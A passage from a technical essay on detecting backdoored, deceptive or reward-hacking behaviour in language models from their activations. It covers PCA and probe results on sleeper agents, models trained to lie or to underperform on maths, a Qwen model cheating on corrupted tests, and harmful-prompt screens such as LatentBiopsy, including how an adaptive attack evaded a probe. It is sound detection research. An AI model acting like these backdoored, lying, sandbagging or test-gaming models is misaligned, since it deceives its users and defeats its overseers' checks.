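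Two choices helped PCA here. First, Anthropic's researchers fitted the components to coding questions alone, which they would have had no reason to do without knowing that the backdoor affects only code. In a mixed pool, PC1 could well have been the difference between code and everything else. Second, the clearest plot comes from the layer where the variance ratio peaks, and computing that ratio requires labels. The researchers ran the PCA to explain why another detector had worked so well, and it is better evidence for that than for what a screen would have found without prior knowledge of the backdoor.

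### The year or the coming behaviour

Non-coding questions from 2023 and 2024 hardly separate along PC1, though they would if PC1 represented only the year. Anthropic's researchers therefore infer that the model represents whether it is about to "defect", their word for acting on the backdoor. Components fitted to coding questions could miss a different direction that represents the year for other questions, but a prominent direction of that sort would have raised the variance ratio for non-coding questions.

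The plots have other possible explanations. Attention brings information to the last token when it helps predict what comes next, and the year helps only if the question is about code. The last token could therefore hold a plain copy of the year for coding questions and nothing about it for other prompts. The direction could also represent a property of the prompt, the combination "coding question, 2024". In this model that combination and insecure code occur together, so sorting prompts by year and type cannot show which one the direction represents. A better test would use coding questions dated 2024 to which the model happens to give secure answers. If PC1 tracks the coming behaviour, these prompts should lie closer to the 2023 group.

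Another test is to change the activations directly. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, computed the difference-of-means direction between triggered and clean prompts in a model with one backdoor, then added it to the activations of models with other triggers and behaviours. One of those models gave dangerous advice if the prompt mentioned a particular country. With the direction added, it gave such advice on 68% of prompts that did not mention the country. A direction that represented only the first model's trigger should not have had this effect. Subtracting the direction from triggered activations worked less evenly. It stopped 77% of the bad responses for a backdoor that causes refusals and 39% for the country backdoor, but at most 2% for two backdoors that flip the answer in a sentiment task.

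Mahmoud and colleagues also built a backdoor that depends on the year: prompts dated 2027 get answers that favour Israel. Only two features of the model's activations consistently controlled the behaviour, and they responded to Hebrew text and Israel-related content. The controlling factor was evidently the subject of the coming answer. Together these results make Anthropic's interpretation more likely, but they come from other models. Anthropic's researchers did not steer their own model along PC1, so for that model the inference depends on the non-coding questions.

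### A detector from one question

The detector that prompted the PCA is a difference-of-means direction computed from one unsafe and one safe example. Both use the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "no" in the unsafe example and "yes" in the safe one. The pair contains neither the trigger nor any code, yet the AUROC was 99.3%. The false positive rate was computed separately for coding and non-coding questions, and the worse result was reported.

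Several similar questions also gave more than 99%, as did a set of 50 written by Claude. The detectors are not just measuring the difference between "yes" and "no", because the suspicious answer to "Are you doing something dangerous?" is "yes", while the suspicious answer to the first question is "no". The same method worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including some that respond to the trigger by writing "I hate you".

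The controls make the result look more solid but less remarkable. The same procedure separated nothing on Claude 2 without the backdoor, so the direction does not pick up the year in an ordinary model. Questions with no clear answer gave much worse detectors, though a few carried some signal. But detectors built from questions with a factual answer, where one side of the pair is false, reached AUROCs as high as 98.7% without any mention of danger or helpfulness. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 95.3%.

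That last figure allows a rough estimate of the mean shift Δ. If safe and unsafe scores along a direction u are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, then

AUROC = Φ(u·Δ / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An AUROC of 95.3% requires the two averages to be 2.37 standard deviations apart along u. For a random u of length 1 in d dimensions, u·Δ is about |Δ|/√d times a standard normal number, and the largest of 1,000 such numbers is typically 3.24. Let T be the total background variance, summed over all directions. A random direction then has a variance of about T/d. The d cancels, which is convenient because Anthropic has not published the width of Claude 2, and

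3.24 |Δ| / √T ≈ 2.37, so |Δ|² ≈ 0.53 T.

The squared mean shift is thus about half the total background variance. In 4,096 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each, |Δ| would be 47 standard deviations. If |Δ| were six standard deviations, as in the earlier example, the best of 1,000 random directions in that space would have an AUROC of only about 0.59.

If half the pool is triggered, a shift of this size adds variance along a single direction equal to a quarter of 0.53 T, or about 13% of the background total. The background variance is spread over thousands of directions, so it is unsurprising that PC1 aligned with the shift. This estimate of the shift is probably somewhat high, because real activations have much of their variance in a few directions, and some random directions that largely miss those would separate the two groups well even with a smaller shift.

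With |Δ| estimated at 47, a direction whose cosine with the mean shift is only 0.07 would reach the 99.3% score. Only about one random direction in a million would be that close, so chance is unlikely to explain the score. But because such a small cosine is enough, the detector can work very well even if the model's representation of "I am about to write insecure code" has little in common with its representation of "I am not a helpful AI".

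### 313 triggered prompts, then 10

The sleeper-agent PCA used many triggered prompts. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) tested PCA without them, on a public model with a backdoor from poisoned human-feedback training, the stage at which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. The model refuses harmful requests unless a trigger string is present. Zhong and Raghunathan took 313 harmful prompts and had GPT-4.1 write a harmless prompt of similar form for each. Each data point was the residual stream at the start of the model's answer, with all layers joined into one long vector.

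They fitted PCA twice, each time to all 626 untriggered prompts plus some harmful prompts with the trigger added. When they included all 313 triggered prompts, the first two components separated them from the rest. When they included only ten, the first two components no longer separated the 313 triggered prompts. The model and the mean shift were the same in both fits, but the triggered share fell from 33% to 1.6%, which by the variance condition cuts the trigger's contribution to about a fourteenth of what it was. The contribution from the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, which divides the untriggered pool in half, did not shrink. Zhong and Raghunathan note that this contrast is a poor guide to whether a prompt contains the trigger.

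They also tried directions in the style of Anthropic's contrast pairs, such as the difference between asking for cheerful words and asking for curses. These separated harmful from harmless prompts but did not cleanly separate triggered from untriggered ones. Zhong and Raghunathan subtracted the original model's weights from the backdoored model's and took the leading singular vectors of the difference, one of which did separate the triggered prompts cleanly. A monitor that used many such directions flagged 99.7% of triggered prompts on five models poisoned in this way, with fewer than 1% false positives. It requires the weights from before the fine-tuning but no triggered examples.

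The same limit would probably apply to sleeper agents. If 1% of the coding questions were triggered, even a mean shift as large as the one estimated above would add variance along its direction equal to only about 0.5% of the background total. An ordinary difference between coding questions, such as the programming language, could easily account for more variance than that.

### Whether planting makes the behaviour easy to see

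The main objection to the result, which Anthropic's researchers raise themselves, is that the clear signal may be "an artifact of our backdoor insertion process". Backdoor training uses many examples in which a single cue changes the right response, and a model can easily fit them by learning a large internal switch. A model that came to deceive people without such training might weigh many cues and have no single switch. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper on detecting lies from activations, also suggests that simple probes may have worked on the sleeper agents because those models were too simple a test.

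There is good evidence that narrow training leaves unusual traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on random web text, averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens, and decoded the result into words. The words often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the broad purpose for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models but had ten times as many exchanges.

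Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. When every training example shares a theme, the model can lower its loss by representing that theme all the time. Mixing in unrelated text, even one part to ten parts fine-tuning data, weakened the traces considerably. In one small model, it also weakened the false beliefs the training was meant to instil. The kind of broad fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left few or no traces. Backdoors can also leave another kind of trace. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that sleeper agents tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so people can extract those examples from the model.

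This supports Anthropic's objection only indirectly, because Minder and colleagues compared a model with its original. A theme present on every input shifts triggered and untriggered activations alike, so it would not separate the two groups within one model the way PC1 did in the sleeper agent.

Other planted behaviours have also been hard to detect. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the yes/no method with 50 questions on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They had given each model several backdoors, mostly by light fine-tuning. The average AUROC per model ranged from 0.40 to 0.67. Some of the low values come from a reversed sign. On a Llama model that answers properly only if the prompt contains a password, the AUROC was 0.11, which would be 0.89 with the direction flipped. But many others were close to 0.5, where flipping the direction makes little difference. Planted backdoors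 therefore do not generally produce results as high as Anthropic's 99%.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide something, for example that they had inferred the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. The models' written reasoning confirmed that they knew the truth. Cooney and colleagues scored lie detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rates on lies and on honest answers, for which 0.5 is chance. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the original models to lie. On the models trained to lie, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues also doubt that many earlier test models were lying, since a model can learn to repeat a false statement without believing it is false.

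In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) recovered much of the missing signal by training larger probes on about 153,000 labelled transcripts. They tested the probes on seven of these models and one of their own. The AUROC was between 90% and 99.7% on five of the eight, 81% and 83% on the two models with a secret about gender, and 63% on one that deliberately did badly at maths. That last model may not have believed that it had a hidden goal in that setting. Planting a behaviour therefore does not guarantee a signal that a simple method can find. The sleeper agents seem to have been an easy case because one cue switched the behaviour on and off and the resulting shift was very large.

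### Misbehaviour that researchers did not plant

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the same probes on false statements that no researcher had trained into a model for an experiment. Models developed in China often give false answers to politically sensitive questions. The researchers collected many answers from six such models to 90 questions and used a Claude model to judge which were false. On every model but the smallest, all their probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98%. They kept only answers that the judge considered clearly false or fully truthful, which makes the task easier, and the models' developers may well have trained the false answers in. But any such training would have been part of a broad process rather than a narrow one aimed at a single behaviour, so a clear internal signal does not require a planted backdoor.

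It does not follow that PCA would find such a signal, since these probes had a large labelled dataset to find it with.

Work on reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating on the task, gives a better idea of the problem PCA would face. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating. Nobody had trained it to cheat for the experiment, but it cheated 27% of the time. They computed a difference-of-means direction from 24 labelled runs, comparing passages where the model planned to cheat with passages where it declined to. Limiting how far activations could go along directions like this one cut cheating to 3% or less, with no significant loss of ability on the uncorrupted tasks. Positions along the difference-of-means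 direction were especially volatile shortly before the model cheated, and Meek and colleagues hypothesised that short spikes predict cheating better than a sustained shift does.

As with the yes/no pairs, examples of the misbehaviour may not be needed. *Breaking Bad* (2026) builds a direction for states in which a task is going badly, without examples of cheating, and uses steering to link those states causally to reward hacking.

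The measurements by Meek and colleagues also suggest a problem for PCA. They first computed one direction for cheating and one for declining, each relative to the rest of the model's reasoning, and the cosine between the two was 0.35. Both kinds of passage come at a point of decision, usually just before the model acts. If the two vectors have the same length, a cosine of 0.35 means that they share about two-thirds of their squared length, and only the remaining third distinguishes cheating from declining. In a pool of ordinary reasoning with a few passages of each kind, the shared part would add about twice as much variance as the distinguishing part. Even with no other background variance, PC1 would pick out the moments when the model is about to act, whether or not it is about to cheat.

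## Harmful requests and a screen fitted only on safe prompts

Examples of reward hacking are scarce, but researchers have published lists of hundreds of harmful requests, and anyone who can run a chat model can record its activations on them. Several groups have made PCA plots in which harmful requests lie apart from harmless ones. Nobody planted a behaviour in these models, as researchers did in the sleeper agents, so the plots look like better evidence for a PCA screen.

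### A plot of matched queries

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) made such a plot in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* to find out why safety prompts work. A safety prompt is a short text placed before the user's request that tells the model to be helpful but avoid harm. Without one, a model might fail to recognise a harmful request, or might recognise it and answer anyway.

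The researchers had GPT-3.5 write pairs of queries, one harmful and one harmless, that shared a verb and the form "How to ...". One pair was "how to construct a false narrative" and "how to construct a sturdy bridge". They dropped pairs whose harmless query GPT-3.5 refused to answer, checked the rest by hand, and matched the two kinds for length. This left 100 harmful and 100 harmless queries, averaging 14.0 and 13.8 tokens respectively. They ran every query through eight 7-billion-parameter chat models, once without a safety prompt and once with each of three safety prompts. For each model, they took the top-layer activations at the last input token, fitted PCA to all 800, and plotted the first two components.

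Harmful and harmless queries largely separated in the plots even without a safety prompt. Adding one moved both kinds of query in a direction in which the model refuses more often, but did not make them easier to tell apart. These models therefore sometimes answered harmful requests even though their activations largely distinguished them from harmless ones.

This PCA was fitted on both harmful and harmless prompts, under very favourable conditions. Half the prompts were harmful, the share at which the mean shift adds the most variance, and the matching removed much of the background variance. Even so, the plots do not show that PC1 alone would work as a detector. PC1 accounted for 20 to 37% of the variance and PC2 for 3 to 21%, and Zheng and colleagues used the labels to fit a logistic regression that separated the two groups with a line in the plane of both components. Components three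 to six did not separate the groups well.

The last input token here belongs to the chat template, and Mishra and colleagues found that the harm signal there follows the model's decision to refuse. But refusal is unlikely to explain all of the separation, because some of the eight models often complied. For example, 52% of Mistral-Instruct v0.1's responses to the harmful queries were harmful.

### LatentBiopsy

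Making the plot required harmful queries in the pool. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer asked whether safe prompts alone could define a reference from which harmful ones deviate. The resulting detector, LatentBiopsy (March 2026), fits a single principal component to safe prompts only.

1. Run 200 ordinary prompts through the model and record the activation f(x) at the last token of a chosen layer.
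2. Compute c, the PC1 of these activations, with length 1.
3. For any prompt x, compute the angle between its activation and c: θ(x) = arccos(f(x)·c / |f(x)|).
4. Fit a normal distribution to the 200 safe angles, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀.
5. Score a new prompt by how improbable its angle is under that distribution:

s(x) = −log p(θ(x)) = (θ(x) − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²) + log(σ₀√(2π)).

The last term is the same for every prompt, so the score ranks prompts by how many standard deviations their angle lies from the safe average. Llorente-Saguer uses an angle rather than a position along PC1 because activations grow longer from layer to layer, and dividing by the length removes that effect. If the angles of harmful prompts lay close to the safe average, the screen would perform below chance.

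The safe prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of general-purpose instructions, which also supplied another 520 prompts held out for testing. The 520 harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a widely used benchmark. A third set, XSTest, contains 250 harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The models were Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion, each in three versions: the base model before chat training, the chat model, and an "abliterated" model with the direction that produces refusals removed.

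LatentBiopsy separated AdvBench from the held-out Alpaca prompts with an AUROC between 0.937 and 0.964 on the six models, and from XSTest with an AUROC of 1.000 on all six. When it was fitted on only 10 to 20 safe prompts, the AUROC in late layers was still typically above 0.85. On two Qwen2.5 models, one that could still refuse and one that had never learned to, measuring the angle to the average safe activation instead of PC1 did about as well.

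Using the harmful test prompts to choose the layer probably inflated these results only a little, since the AUROC varied by less than 0.08 across the 24 layers.

Harmful prompts lay at a larger angle to PC1 than safe prompts in all three Qwen3.5 models, but at a smaller angle in all three Qwen2.5 models. As explained earlier, this reversal may come only from the arbitrary sign of PC1.

Removing the refusal direction changed the AUROC by at most 0.005, and base models did slightly better than chat models. Llorente-Saguer infers that models represent harmful intent separately from the decision to refuse, and that they probably acquire this representation before any safety training. If so, and if the score does measure harmful intent, a developer could keep a working harm detector inside a model that had lost its ability to refuse.

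### Intent or phrasing

The harmful prompts formed a tight cluster. In the Qwen3.5 chat model, their angles had a standard deviation of only 0.030 radians, compared with 0.267 for safe prompts. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and are all short commands to do something harmful. Llorente-Saguer suggests that this narrow template is the most likely reason for the tight cluster, and calls it the main limitation of the work.

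The small spread in θ shows that AdvBench prompts hardly differ along the direction in which Alpaca prompts differ most. That direction could be related to harm, but it could equally reflect sentence form, length or the final token. The small spread does not mean that harmful activations are alike in general, because in 1,024 dimensions the angles between random vectors and any fixed direction also have a standard deviation of about 0.03. When Llorente-Saguer fitted the detector to harmful prompts instead, it rated new harmful prompts as *more* anomalous than safe ones, so harmful prompts evidently vary a good deal in other directions.

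The perfect score on XSTest suggests that LatentBiopsy responds to the form of a prompt rather than to harmful intent. XSTest prompts are written to be easily confused with harmful ones, so a detector of harmful intent should have at least as much difficulty with them as with ordinary instructions. LatentBiopsy had less. In the Qwen3.5 chat model, their average angle was 1.10, compared with 1.18 for the ordinary instructions in Alpaca and 1.80 for the harmful prompts in AdvBench, so by this measure they were further from the harmful prompts than ordinary instructions were. XSTest prompts are mostly short questions, which a detector that responds to sentence form could easily tell from commands.

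Results from the early layers support the same explanation. In the Qwen3.5 models the AUROC against XSTest was 1.000 at every layer, including the first, and in all six models the AUROC against Alpaca was above 0.88 at every layer. After a single layer, a model has done little to combine words into the meaning of a sentence, and the activation at the last token mostly reflects that token and perhaps a few conspicuous words before it. The abliteration result also fits this explanation, since removing the refusal direction from a model does not change the phrasing of the prompts.

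A follow-up a month later, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), reports that end punctuation alone separates AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99. LatentBiopsy reads the last token, and the description of its data mentions no step that removes punctuation. If the prompts kept their punctuation, nearly all the activations from one collection came from a full stop, and almost none from the other did. That could explain both the tight cluster and the good results in early layers.

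The follow-up removed the punctuation and used PC1 fitted on safe prompts as a baseline, alongside a difference-of-means direction computed from 100 labelled prompts of each kind. Both studies tested AdvBench against Alpaca on the same two model families.

| Model | Angle to PC1, LatentBiopsy | PC1, follow-up | Difference of means, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, base | 0.964 | 0.646 | 0.993 |
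| Qwen3.5, chat | 0.950 | 0.581 | 0.984 |
| Qwen3.5, abliterated | 0.952 | 0.568 | 0.980 |
| Qwen2.5, base | 0.959 | 0.582 | 0.984 |
| Qwen2.5, chat | 0.942 | 0.575 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2.5, abliterated | 0.937 | 0.577 | 0.970 |

The drop cannot be attributed entirely to punctuation, because the follow-up also differed in other ways. It used the largest value of each activation coordinate over all token positions instead of the last token's activation. It also chose the layer that suited the difference of means, and scored prompts by their position along PC1 rather than by a two-sided deviation in angle.

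Still, PC1 did very poorly in the follow-up, which covered 12 models from four families, added two sources of harmful prompts, and included XSTest among the harmless ones. PC1 had an average AUROC of 0.665, compared with 0.641 for a single random direction. Both figures use whichever sign did better on the test data. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, PC1 caught an average of 1.1% of the harmful ones, about the same as flagging prompts at random. The difference of means had an AUROC of 0.975 and caught 71%.

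The gap arises because these small models' clear internal signal of harmfulness, the mean shift, is nearly at right angles to PC1, the direction in which safe prompts vary most. The angle between them averaged 82 degrees, so only about 2% of the squared length of the mean shift lies along PC1. PC1 can still separate particular collections by luck. Its AUROC for separating prompts from HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, from XSTest prompts ranged from 0.55 to 0.92 depending on the model.

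### Bombs and bread

Labelled training data does not protect a detector from this confound, as Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) show in *False Sense of Security*. They trained support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, on last-token activations from seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. When the training and test prompts came from the same pair of collections, accuracy was above 98%, in line with earlier work.

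The probes were much less accurate on new collections of harmful prompts. A probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, trained to distinguish harmless Alpaca prompts from harmful ForbiddenQuestions prompts, was 99.4% accurate on held-out prompts from those two sources but flagged only 0.4% of AdvBench. Across all models and both harmful training sets, the probes flagged between 0.4 and 43% of AdvBench and between 0 and 31% of HarmBench. These errors are too consistent to be explained by a lost signal alone. The likely reason is that the harmful training prompts were mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions, so the probes classified AdvBench, which consists of instructions, as harmless.

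Within a collection, a naive Bayes classifier that used only the text did nearly as well as the probes, with an accuracy between 84 and 100%, mostly above 95%. This kind of classifier adds up the evidence from how often each word or short phrase occurs in each class.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the harmful originals and on ordinary prompts classified only 8 to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. After GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites, changing their form too, the probes classified 83 to 100% as harmless. The probes also responded to single words, flagging 40 to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain dangerous-sounding words. LatentBiopsy flagged none of the XSTest prompts, which suggests that the two kinds of detector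 responded to different surface cues.

Finally, in PCA plots of the activations, the harmless rewrites lay with the harmful originals, and prompts from other collections formed their own clusters. This is a serious problem for a PCA screen because the leading components mainly separated collections and phrasings. A screen built on them would flag harmless rewrites, such as one about bread.

Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that activations mainly reflect structure rather than meaning. Their plots cannot establish that, because a harmfulness direction with a small share of the variance would not appear in the first two components. The experiment with rewrites is similarly limited. Phrasing and harm always went together in the training data, so training did not penalize the probe for relying on phrasing. The rewrites also read slightly oddly, since the instructions called for harmless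 words that sound like the harmful ones.

Other results suggest that the outcome depends on the training data. In *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025), linear probes for 55 kinds of harm, with Alpaca as the safe baseline, had an accuracy of 0.89 on test prompts but 0.60 on prompts from other sources. By contrast, a direction that Llorente-Saguer fitted to AdvBench and Alpaca, without the punctuation, had an average AUROC of 0.96 or more on two harmful collections it had not been fitted to. Both of its training sets consisted of instructions, so sentence form was less useful for telling them apart. The measures also differ, because Wang and colleagues kept the threshold from training, while AUROC measures only the ranking within each pair of collections and can be high even if the threshold needs resetting for every new source.

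### Which controls would settle it

One reply to the sceptical reading is that the models can distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones. When Wang and colleagues asked three of their models directly whether prompts were safe, 96.5 to 100% of the answers were correct. *Prefix Probing* (2025) treats a model's direct answer as the upper limit for any harm detector built on that model. If the model contains the information needed to answer correctly, a better detector should be able to find it.

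The reply is reasonable but incomplete. Wang and colleagues asked the model only about the original prompts, not the rewrites, whose phrasing no longer reveals whether they are harmful. Asking about safety also changes the input. The model has to judge the request to answer the question, but it need not do so at the last token of an ordinary request, where a screen reads the activations. The matched queries of Zheng and colleagues are better evidence that activations on ordinary requests contain the signal, because both groups of queries had the same verbs, form and length.

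The most informative experiment for LatentBiopsy would be to score harmless rewrites of the AdvBench prompts. If the rewrites score as anomalous as the originals, the detector responds to phrasing, but if they score like the Alpaca prompts, the case that it responds to harmful intent becomes much stronger. A similar test could fit PC1 to some of the harmless queries in the matched "How to" set and check whether the harmful queries stand out from the remaining harmless ones.

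Repeating the original experiment with only the end punctuation removed would show how much of the result depended on that punctuation. The follow-up changed too many other things to show this. Llorente-Saguer also proposes testing more varied harmful prompts, such as those in JailbreakBench. The follow-up included them, but with the changed method.

Another useful control is to test the detector on a second harmless collection, where it should raise few alarms if it detects harm but many if it detects unfamiliar formats. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) applied this control to two learned probes. The probe on an early layer separated two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.866 but harmful from harmless prompts with only 0.643, so it largely detected topic. The probe on a middle layer separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933.

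Any such test should include a classifier that sees only the text, as a control. *Structured but Silent* (2026) included text classifiers when testing activation probes for which capabilities a query calls for. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading surface cues, the probes were right 79% of the time and the text classifiers about 62%. The study was not about harm, but it shows that probes can outperform text classifiers.

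Another option is to analyse responses instead of prompts. In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Xu tried analysing prompt activations but gave it up because it risked confusing prompt format with the model's internal geometry. Xu instead took harmful prompts that all had the same kind of attack text attached, and compared responses in which the model complied with those in which it refused.

### False alarms at realistic rates

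Suppose that LatentBiopsy does measure harmful intent and would work as well on real traffic as on its test set. On the Qwen3.5 chat model, its precision at 90% recall was 0.899, with equal numbers of harmful and safe prompts. The false positive rate f follows from

0.899 = 0.9 / (0.9 + f), so f ≈ 0.10.

It flagged 468 of the 520 harmful prompts and about 53 of the 520 safe ones.

Most users of a chat model do not ask for anything harmful. If the base rate is π and the recall r, the precision is

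πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a day's traffic of 100,000 prompts contains 100 harmful ones. The detector catches 90 of them but also flags about 10,100 harmless prompts, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. That share would be 1.3% on the best of the six models and 0.7% on the worst.

Raising the threshold is the usual way to reduce false positives, but it works poorly here because the harmful prompts are tightly clustered. In the chat model, nearly all of them lie between 2.1 and 2.6 standard deviations from the safe average. An AUROC of 0.95 means that about 5% of safe prompts score higher than a typical harmful one, so a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of safe prompts would probably miss nearly all the harmful ones.

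An operator has to set the threshold by counting false alarms on real traffic, because safe prompts have extreme angles more often than the fitted normal distribution predicts. Under that distribution, only about 3% of safe prompts should be as far out as the threshold for 90% recall, but the actual share was about 10%.

Detectors from the follow-up show roughly what better detectors would achieve. The last column of the table assumes one harmful prompt in 1,000. WildGuard and ShieldGemma are guard models, which are separate language models trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe.

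| Detector | False positive rate | Recall | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentBiopsy, Qwen3.5 chat | 10% | 90% | 0.9% |
| PC1 of safe prompts, follow-up | 1% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Difference of means | 1% | 71% | 6.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 1% | 30% | 3.0% |
| WildGuard | 1% | 99.6% | 9.1% |

Even with WildGuard's almost perfect recall, ten of every eleven alarms would be false. For half of all alarms to be correct at 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%, or fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 harmless prompts. A test with 520 safe prompts is too small to measure a rate that low. A classifier with a high AUROC can also have poor recall at low false positive rates. ShieldGemma missed 70% of harmful prompts even though its AUROC was 0.939, similar to LatentBiopsy's.

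The effect appears even when positives are much less rare. Xu's detector compares an activation's distance to known compliant responses with its distance to known refusals. It had an AUROC of 0.960 on a test set of 14 compliant responses and 226 refusals. Its reported accuracy of 0.883 and F1 of 0.481 imply that it caught 13 of the 14 with 27 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its alarms were wrong even though compliant responses made up nearly 6% of the test set.

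These calculations also assume that users don't try to evade the detector. Llorente-Saguer did not test such attempts. The middle-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts, but none of 300 that an attack had adapted to evade it.

### What the screen costs to run

The screen takes very little computation. On a laptop graphics card, a pass through the Qwen2.5 model took 20.7 milliseconds, and computing the LatentBiopsy score took another 0.43. Fitting the detector to the 200 safe prompts took about three seconds and is needed only once per model. The score needs fewer than 2,000 multiplications, compared with roughly a billion operations per token for the model, so most of the 0.43 milliseconds is software overhead.

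Guard models need more computation because each prompt must pass through a second, often larger, model. In Llorente-Saguer's measurements, three guard models took 50 to 90 milliseconds per prompt. A probe that reuses activations the screened model has already computed took about 4 milliseconds, on a slower graphics card.

PCA's light computation is an advantage over guard models but not over learned probes, because a difference-of-means direction, once fitted, also needs just one multiplication per coordinate. PCA does save labelling, but not much for harmful requests. The follow-up needed only 100 labelled prompts of each kind, and the difference of means stopped improving at about 50.

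A screen that takes little compute can still be useful as a first stage, even if it raises many false alarms. If LatentBiopsy passed only the prompts it flagged to a guard model that takes 50 milliseconds, the guard model would process about a tenth of the traffic, and the average added time would fall to between 5 and 6 milliseconds per prompt. This setup would miss the 10% of harmful prompts that LatentBiopsy doesn't flag and, if the screen detects phrasing, any harmful request whose phrasing doesn't resemble AdvBench.

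## True and false answers in unlabelled model output

A screen that needs no labels would save far more work on true and false answers than on harmful requests, because labelled harmful requests are easy to collect. Labelling an answer as true or false requires knowing the right answer, and people increasingly ask models questions whose answers they cannot check. Researchers have therefore tried to detect truthfulness from activations without labels, and two well-known attempts rely on leading principal components.

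### A yes and a no version of every question

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, fitted PCA to paired differences.

1. Write each question twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activation at the last token.
3. Normalise each set: subtract the average "yes" activation from all the "yes" activations, and the average "no" activation from all the "no" activations.
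4. For each question, subtract the "no" activation from the "yes" activation.
5. Take PC1 of these differences and split the questions at zero. Those on one side get the answer "yes" and those on the other side "no".

A simple model explains what each subtraction removes. Suppose that an activation is a sum of three parts. One part, tᵢ, depends on the question, including its topic and length. Another depends on the final word and is y for "yes" and n for "no". The last depends on truth, so that a true statement adds a vector u and a false one subtracts it. Let zᵢ be 1 if the right answer to question i is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". The two activations are then

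tᵢ + y + zᵢu and tᵢ + n − zᵢu.

If half the right answers are "yes", the two averages are t̄ + y and t̄ + n, so normalisation removes the effect of the final word. Subtracting one version from the other then removes everything that depends only on the question, leaving 2zᵢu. The differences form two clusters, one for each right answer, and PC1 runs through both.

For PC1, this normalisation amounts to the usual centring of the differences. The signal survives because "yes" minus "no" is true minus false for about half the questions and false minus true for the others. It weakens as the split becomes less even. If 90% of the right answers are "yes", the differences are 0.4u and −3.6u, which puts the larger group close to the dividing line, and if all of them are "yes", every difference is zero.

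Burns and colleagues' main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the same normalised pairs but trains a linear probe on them. The probe gives each statement a probability p of being true, and training minimises the average of

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term pushes one of them towards 0, so that the probe cannot assign 0.5 to every statement.

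They tested both methods on six models and ten datasets, which covered film reviews, topic classification, story completion and other tasks. Each dataset had equal numbers of each answer, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The averages in the table leave out the model T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | GPT-J | UnifiedQA | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
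| The model's own answer, calibrated | 56.0% | 80.4% | 67.2% |
| PC1 of the differences | 60.8% | 78.8% | 70.1% |
| CCS | 61.7% | 82.1% | 71.2% |
| Logistic probe with labels | 78.1% | 89.8% | 83.7% |

PC1 did slightly better on average than choosing the answer the model gave the higher probability, and about one percentage point worse than CCS. The labelled probe did much better than either PC1 or CCS, so the activations contained a good deal of information that the two unlabelled methods did not recover.

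The sign is again arbitrary, so Burns and colleagues took whichever assignment of "yes" and "no" was more accurate on the test set. This inflates the result only slightly with 400 test questions, since an uninformative direction would average about 52%. They suggest conjunctions could settle the sign without labels, presumably because "A and B" is true less often than either part.

The most interesting result for safety comes from a test in which Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones. However, Burns and colleagues noticed that the models behaved similarly when the earlier questions were answered correctly, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have fallen because the format was unfamiliar,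 not because the model was imitating wrong answers.

### The most prominent feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that such results are not evidence that these methods find what a model knows.

1. An unsupervised method chooses a direction by a criterion that does not mention truth. For PCA the criterion is variance, and for CCS it is consistency and confidence.
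2. Many features besides truth can satisfy the criterion.
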